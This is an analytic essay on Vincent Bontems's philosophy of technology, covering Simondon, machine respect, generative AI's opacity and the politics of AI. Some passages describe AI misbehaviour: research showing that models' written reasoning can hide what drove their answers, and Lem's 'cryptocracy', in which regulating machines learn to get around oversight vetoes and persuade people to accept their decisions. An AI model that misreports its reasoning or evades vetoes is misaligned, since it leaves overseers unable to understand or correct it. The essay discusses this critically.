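The mathematics of quantum mechanics doesn't force anyone to give up particles. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles have exact positions at all times, and the predictions are the same. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) argues that every theory sets its own conditions for what counts as one and the same thing. Classical mechanics uses particles and electromagnetism uses waves, so quantum mechanics may need a concept of its own. This is a good argument against taking particles for granted, but a weaker one for adopting Simondon's vocabulary, because his "phase" lacks the exactness of a phase in quantum mechanics. Bontems himself distinguishes metaphor from analogy, and he and de Ronde need an analogy between the two kinds of phase.

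### The respectful machine

In 2018 Bontems published "The respectful machine", on Simondon's ethics of technology in the era of robots, which tops Cairn.info's list of his most viewed articles. Robots raise the question of respect because Simondon thought they embodied a mistake about machines. In 1958 he described two contradictory attitudes. People treat machines as lumps of matter with a use but no meaning, but they also imagine them as robots with hostile intentions. They then try to keep machines enslaved, believing this will prevent a revolt.

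*La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) reprints a passage in which Simondon traces this robot to a desire for power. Someone who wants to dominate others dreams of a machine that will think, want and live for him, and hands his humanity over to it. In his view, such a robot has no inner life, does not exist, and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. According to *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Simondon preferred to think of humans as conductors of an orchestra of machines, who have to know what each instrument can do.

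Simondon also compared the philosopher's task of winning recognition for machines to the abolition of slavery. Bontems took up the comparison in a 2013 article whose title translates as "Slaves and machines, same struggle". The obvious objection is that slavery was wrong because of what it did to people who could suffer and had lives of their own to lead, while machines have no interests. Devillers points out in *From traditional man-machine interfaces to empathic machines* that a robot only simulates emotions, cannot suffer and has no desires of its own.

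Simondon would have agreed about the robot. In his view, a machine contains human intelligence and human gestures, and people who use it without understanding it cut themselves off from both. Respecting a machine then means learning how it works. For designers, it also means not using a casing to make an old mechanism look new, a practice Simondon disliked. These demands are sensible, but they benefit users and inventors rather than the machines. The reply explains what respect for machines could mean, but it gives up most of the comparison with slavery.

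A respectful machine might also be one whose designers have built respect into the way it runs. Bontems explains what this means in a talk in Bern, published in the Association Ferdinand Gonseth's *Valeur du savoir et savoir des valeurs* (2023). He borrows from Gonseth the view that some values are universal although the rules that put them into practice need revising, as happened with the abolition of slavery and votes for women. He argues that technological progress is one of these values. Simondon's associated milieu consisted of the physical conditions a machine needs, to which Bontems adds the conditions that living things need. Safety standards already protect the people who operate machines, and he wants engineers to extend the same care to other species.

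According to the organisers' summary, Bontems showed the importance of extending ethics to non-human living beings and to machines. In the talk itself, he treats the two differently, because a machine can destroy the conditions living beings need to live, whereas machines matter because people can always make them work better. This distinction fits a footnote in the chapter on current uses, where he objects to Latour's habit of grouping animals and machines as "non-humans".

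In practice, he asks designers to examine a machine's whole life, from manufacture to repair and recycling, and to judge it together with its surroundings. His first example is the gas engine in a sealed Dutch greenhouse. It provides light and heat, and the plants absorb the carbon dioxide from its exhaust, so he considers it the right technology in the right place. He thinks the same engine is irresponsible as a way of moving people. The contrast is useful, but he judges the greenhouse too favorably. The carbon in a tomato returns to the air soon after someone eats it, so an engine burning fossil gas still warms the climate.

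His second example is the tidal power station on the Rance estuary in Brittany, which opened in 1966. Simondon had expected French tidal stations to use Guimbal's turbine. Bontems illustrated the turbine in 2009 with a model of the Rance station, but in Bern he pointed out that the station never adopted Guimbal's system. These can both be right, since a generator can sit in a watertight bulb without a bath of oil. The dam cut the estuary off from the tides. The estuary silted up and lost its salt, and the ecosystem behind the dam collapsed. Mussels later multiplied there, and dolphins learned to come in through the sluices to feed. Bontems admits that the new ecosystem is probably poorer than the old one, but he thinks the damage is tolerable given the low-carbon electricity. However, the theory of concretization provides no way to weigh that local loss against the global gain.

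The same difficulty arises for machines as a whole, because each machine can suit its surroundings while all of them together disturb the climate. Bontems's answer is *regrès*, a kind of progress that reorganises a society to do better with less power. He compares it to ageing well, when experience makes up for declining strength. His proposed reforms include having manufacturers earn money from maintenance instead of replacement, and letting shareholders vote only after holding their shares for a year.

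## Generative AI, its opacity and its politics

Bontems judges machines by how they work, so generative AI is an awkward case for him because nobody can follow everything that happens inside these systems. They produce text, images or other content from patterns that they learn from large bodies of data. In *A Inteligência Artificial à Luz das Ficções Científicas* ("Artificial intelligence in the light of scientific fictions"), Bontems (2025) tries to show that Simondon's philosophy still applies to them. Pedro Mateo Bàez Kritski translated the article from English for a Brazilian philosophy journal.

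### Texts that nobody wrote

Bontems argues that a text, in the strict sense, needs a sender, a receiver and a situation that connects them. A language model only calculates, and its output can look like a text although nobody wrote it. He thinks readers have never faced this before.

The calculation goes roughly like this. A program cuts writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, it works out a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

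P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". If "mat" has a probability of 0.4 after "the cat sat on the", a program that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will choose it four times in ten. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to calculate these probabilities, to make the tokens that people actually wrote next more probable.

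Bontems makes some technical slips here, though they don't undermine his argument. He describes tokens as sequences of four signs, but four characters is a rough average for English. He places the calculation in a "Hilbert space", which is technically correct for any finite list of numbers with the usual measure of angles, but suggests a link with quantum mechanics that doesn't exist. He also presents retrieval-augmented generation as a filter on what the model has produced. As a translator's note explains, the program looks up documents first and gives them to the model along with the question.

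Whether the situation is new depends on what counts as writing. In 1952 Christopher Strachey programmed a computer in Manchester to compose love letters, but he supplied the sentence patterns and word lists himself. A language model has no such stock of ready-made sentences, so Bontems has a point. His argument is weaker when applied to how people use these models. If a doctor asks a model for a letter to a patient, corrects it and signs it, nobody composed the first draft, but the doctor is still the sender, has a reader in mind and is responsible for the mistakes.

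Bontems quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. Simondon took a similar view in a 1953 programme for a seminar on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He drew on the writer Pierre de Latil, who held that a calculating machine doesn't think but can save us from thinking, as a car saves us from walking. Bontems objects to comparing an AI model with a brain, because we understand both badly, but he accepts comparing what the two do for society. Cars, for example, changed where people live even though they work nothing like legs.

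Simondon also came close to imagining a machine that handles meaning. He knew about reading machines for the blind. The first, Edmund Fournier d'Albe's optophone of 1913, turned each printed letter into a changing chord, and users at first read about one word a minute. In the late 1960s Alvin Liberman, at Haskins Laboratories in the United States, realised that a machine should instead find groups of letters that people pronounce together and speak them through a synthesiser. In lectures of 1968–69 Simondon predicted a more general "interpreting machine". He had earlier reserved the role of interpreter for humans, who had to coordinate the machines around them. Bontems thinks AI now threatens that role.

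### Weak and strong opacity

Simondon suggested building his interpreting machine on autocorrelation, a measure of how closely a series matches a shifted copy of itself. Daily temperatures, for example, match well at a shift of one year. Bontems likens this to the way models learn which tokens occur together. The likeness is even closer in the transformer, the design behind most language models. At each layer, a transformer compares every token with the tokens before it and takes most information from those that match best. In "Marie put down her glass because she", the numbers for "she" can take in information from "Marie". The model compares a text with itself, but without a fixed shift, and training determines what counts as a match.

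Engineers understand this principle completely, but they still face what Bontems calls weak opacity, because there are too many operations for a human brain to retrace. A model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second would take more than 6,000 years. Computers help because researchers can use them to repeat the calculation exactly, then change one number and see how the result changes.

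Strong opacity, which Bontems presents only as a hypothesis, would be worse because a model may sort the world into categories foreign to human thought. Even someone who followed every step then wouldn't understand the answer.

Either kind of opacity is a problem for Simondon's method, which begins with a machine's schema, or operating principle. Bontems replies that opacity is relative, and that anyone who knows how a transformer works has a "translucent" view of a language model. He compares this to what Simondon called a pure schema, such as the asymmetric conduction that electronic tubes share with semiconductor diodes.

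The comparison with the diode overstates how much the transformer's principle explains. Someone who knows that a diode conducts in one direction can predict what it will do in a circuit, but nobody can tell from the transformer's principle whether a model will give the right dose of a drug, because that depends on the weights. The principle does explain why a model can invent a plausible reference and why the same question can get two different answers. A user who understands this is less likely to treat the model as an oracle.

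### A shape without its surroundings

Bontems's best example of the limits of prediction is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Participants discussed it at a 2024 conference in Lisbon for the centenary of Simondon's birth. In a cell, a protein takes shape over time and under particular conditions. Bontems points out that AlphaFold predicts the result of this individuation but not the process. It also leaves out the protein's associated milieu, the surroundings its shape depends on. The experiments behind the training data included such surroundings, so AlphaFold may predict a shape that exists only at a certain acidity or around a zinc atom.

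One detail is out of date, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, lets users include zinc and other ions. It still has no setting for acidity and doesn't show how the protein folds. The final shape may be enough for a chemist looking for a place where a drug could attach, but a biologist studying diseases in which proteins misfold also needs to know how they fold.

### Does opacity fall with time?

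Bontems expects generative AI to become more transparent as the technology matures and its processes become more concrete. He already sees glimpses of this transparency in "chains of thought", the intermediate steps that some models write out before an answer. Extending Dijkstra's comparison, he says the submarine sometimes surfaces, so an observer can plot part of its course.

Simondon's own theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. As concretization merges the functions of separate parts, an engineer can no longer take the machine apart and say what each part is for. For example, an engineer can understand the oil in Guimbal's turbine only by considering the whole machine. Simondon thought that a very concrete machine comes to resemble a natural object, which scientists have to study from outside.

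In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a study of the inner workings of one of them. According to the CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage ont-ils une conscience ?* (2026), Anthropic says it has found a space in which Claude "thinks" about ideas without necessarily putting them into words. The CEA asked the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who heads a brain-imaging unit at Saclay, whether machines might have a space for conscious thought like ours. Bontems is concerned with the more modest question of how opaque these models are. If researchers can find such a space, they have made the model a little less opaque.

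But the same finding means the written steps leave something out. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had already shown that these steps can omit what drove an answer. They gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. An observer who plots only the points where the submarine surfaces may therefore get its course wrong. Opacity may still fall, but only if people keep working on it. Bontems has little reason to expect it to fall simply because the technology is maturing.

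### Relevance and invention

Bontems also says that some knowledge now comes from "hybrid cognitive systems" of people and machines. Neither can produce this knowledge alone, because people can't process the volume of information and machines can't judge which of it is relevant.

As early as July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had chosen the problems and translated them into Lean. But to find a proof, a system has to judge which few ideas are relevant among a huge number of useless ones.

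Bontems's claim is more convincing for open-ended research, because no proof checker can determine whether a question is worth asking or which finding matters most. That makes it harder to train a machine to judge relevance in such research, but it doesn't show that a machine never could. His claim is too general, since a machine can already do part of the judging in mathematics.

AlphaProof is also a difficult case for a distinction that Bontems drew in *Au nom de l'innovation* and keeps in the article. He thinks machines can optimise but only living beings can invent, because only they have a pre-individual reserve of unresolved potential. In a 1980 course, Simondon too described automata that learn, such as a teaching program that adapts its questions to the pupil, as finding optimised solutions to problems that someone sets. Bontems could say the same of AlphaProof, since the rules of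 logic fix in advance what counts as a proof. But human mathematicians work under those rules too, and if they invent when they find a difficult proof, it's hard to see why a machine doesn't.

In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert goes further than Bontems and argues that these systems generate nothing new, because they predict from averages of what people have already said. AlphaProof is at least a partial counterexample, because it trained on proofs it found itself as well as on human work. More plausibly, Alombert also worries that people who let such systems write for them will all start to sound alike.

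### An ocean instead of a robot

Simondon dismissed the robot as a myth, but he saw value in fiction. In a 1965–66 course, he argued that "scientific fictions", unlike forecasts, can use images to extend a present tendency so that people feel where it leads as well as understand it.

Bontems (2025) uses the same phrase in *Fictions scientifiques* for a series of thought experiments about what the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges might have done with AI. The 192-page book came out in October 2025 as the first volume of the *Multiversalisme* series. Borges needed fantastic premises for his stories, such as a library that holds every possible book, and Bontems asks whether technology now makes such premises unnecessary. He asks whether an author can write after death, whether every book could have only one reader, and whether the Web of Science, a database of research articles, will disappear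 under an ocean of "voodoo science". A book with a single reader is already possible, since anyone can ask a model for a story that no one else will read.

In the earlier paper *Borges and AI*, machine-learning researchers Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) complain that both enthusiasts and critics picture AI through science fiction about machines that become sentient and rebel. They propose Borges's imagery instead. In his article, Bontems stays with science fiction but chooses a different story.

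In *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, researchers on a station above a distant planet study a living ocean. The ocean sends one of them a copy of his dead wife, made from his memories. She behaves as he remembers her and can't bear to be apart from him. Bontems uses the ocean as a model of an AI that is not an individual. Nobody understands how the ocean works, it operates on a scale far beyond a person's, and the wife's personality exists only in her relation to her husband. Bontems argues that a chatbot's personality is likewise a product of the exchange, and that users can become dependent on it even when they know that nobody is there.

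Bontems also reverses the usual meaning of "hallucination", which is that a model has invented a fact. He says that users hallucinate whenever they take a string of tokens for the thoughts of an individual mind. The reversal is clever, but it blurs the difference between correct and invented answers. That difference matters in practice, since a patient is better off believing a correct answer than an invented one.

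Bontems then pushes the comparison too far. He claims that a model cut off from the network is still virtually one of its terminals, but a copy on a laptop can answer well without a connection. A better reason to deny that a model is an individual is that the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once. Bontems also asks readers to think of the global network as conducting a vast experiment in manipulation on all of us. Lem never settles what the ocean is doing, but companies run the services on the network and have their own purposes. Comparing the network to an ocean can hide the people who make the decisions. Alombert recalls a similar warning from Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis on machines, that talk of artificial brains hides these people behind an anonymous machine.

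### Rule by black box

The satirical novel *Le Littératron* (1964) shows the people behind the machine. Its author, Robert Escarpit, directed a literature institute in Bordeaux and wrote a daily column for *Le Monde*. He began with real research that used computers to identify authors by how often they used certain words. Escarpit reasoned that a machine that can recognise a style might also run in reverse and write in that style. The idea was sound, because a language model uses the same probabilities to score an existing text and to generate a new one. In the novel the machine spreads false news, corrupts science and writes speeches that bring incompetent right-wing populists to power.

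Bontems thinks Escarpit could treat this as comedy because the invention seemed so unlikely and de Gaulle's France so solid. The novel also has only one machine. In 1981 Escarpit described a more serious danger, "hyperdimension", in which information flows through so many different systems that no institution can control it.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of speculation about future technology, Lem had already imagined "intellectronics", machines that amplify thought and that societies use to regulate themselves. Bontems explains how this leads to "cryptocracy", rule by decisions that no one can explain. Unlike in an ordinary conspiracy, nobody is hiding the truth, because even the machines can't put their calculations into human language. They can still produce arguments that persuade people to accept the results. Ethics committees and parliamentary commissions can only veto what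 looks absurd or dangerous, and the machines eventually learn to get around the vetoes.

Engineers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act as its designers intend. Bontems calls it "capitalist alignment" when the owners of capital fix some of the aims in advance. The machines can regulate almost anything, but they are not allowed to redistribute ownership or stop wealth from concentrating. Their decisions are therefore worse than they could be, people resist, and the regime becomes more authoritarian. Lem did not think this inevitable. He distinguished between regulating a capitalist society as it stands and regulating one that people have designed on the basis of sociological research.

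### Citizens decide, machines manage

Bontems's alternative is Multiversalism, whose manifesto he and his co-authors published in the magazine *Solaris* in 2025. Multiversalists alternate between criticism ("yes, but") and invention ("what if?"). Bontems names the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of young philosophers at Warwick in the 1990s, as a forerunner. He rejects the later politics of its central figure, Nick Land, as techno-fascist. He also credits Land with the accelerationist manifesto of 2013, but two left-wing writers, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, wrote it.

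The member he admires most is Mark Fisher. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), Fisher described a widespread sense that people can no longer imagine an alternative to capitalism. He added that those who see the damage most clearly may feel least able to act, and that abandoned projects continue to haunt the present. Bontems finds this lucid but too melancholy. He wants scientists and artists to design an "ecotechnology" together and to invent worlds where it already exists.

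One method is science fiction prototyping, in which people write stories about a technology that doesn't exist yet to explore its consequences. Polytechnique Insights lists it among Bontems's applied work. He complains that companies and state bodies leave out the politics when they use such methods. In *Artificial intelligence and science fiction*, Michaud (2026) describes how well fiction already serves industry and concludes, from a study of about forty films from the 1960s onwards, that science fiction has become the mythology of capitalism's future and helps drive technical progress.

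Bontems proposes that citizens define society's needs through "cyber-democratic" procedures and that AI then manage them, which he hopes would free society from struggles over power. But it's unclear why an assembly of citizens could control machines that could get around a parliamentary commission. Following Lem, he attributes the trouble to asking the machines to preserve capitalism. Yet in his account, regulators lose control because they can't understand the machines' decisions and the machines learn to avoid vetoes, both of which would remain true under a different economic system. Machines that are good at winning acceptance could also influence what citizens say they need.

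People's needs can also conflict. The dam on the Rance produces low-carbon electricity but has damaged an estuary, and people who want both clean power and a healthy estuary have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. That decision is political, and the machine will be making it if they leave it the choice. But if they settle every such case themselves, they keep the power struggles that Bontems hopes to end.

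Alombert offers Wikipedia as a more modest model. Its contributors debate changes in the open, and anyone can correct an article. A power grid would be hard to run that way, but Wikipedia's readers can see who changed what and undo it, and Bontems's plan needs something similar. He could limit AI to tasks whose results citizens can measure themselves, and let citizens replace a system that fails.

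### SPREADS

Bontems's current project is called SPREADS, which stands for "Scenarios of Potential Risk Evolutions through Algorithms and Data in Science", according to Polytechnique Insights. Its partners, budget, methods and results are not public. The name suggests that the project examines how risks might develop as researchers rely more on algorithms. The drowned database in the Borges book would be a suitable scenario.

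The Defence Innovation Agency, which funds the project, had already launched and paid for related experimental programmes on innovation and complex risks between 2020 and 2023, in engineering schools under the armed forces ministry, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Strategic agility*. French defence planners have also used a "Red Team" that includes science fiction writers to imagine futures such as war in space or the collapse of major digital infrastructure. This is close to the state use of fiction that Bontems finds politically empty. Defence funding doesn't prevent him from asking political questions, but he hasn't yet published anything from SPREADS that shows whether he does.
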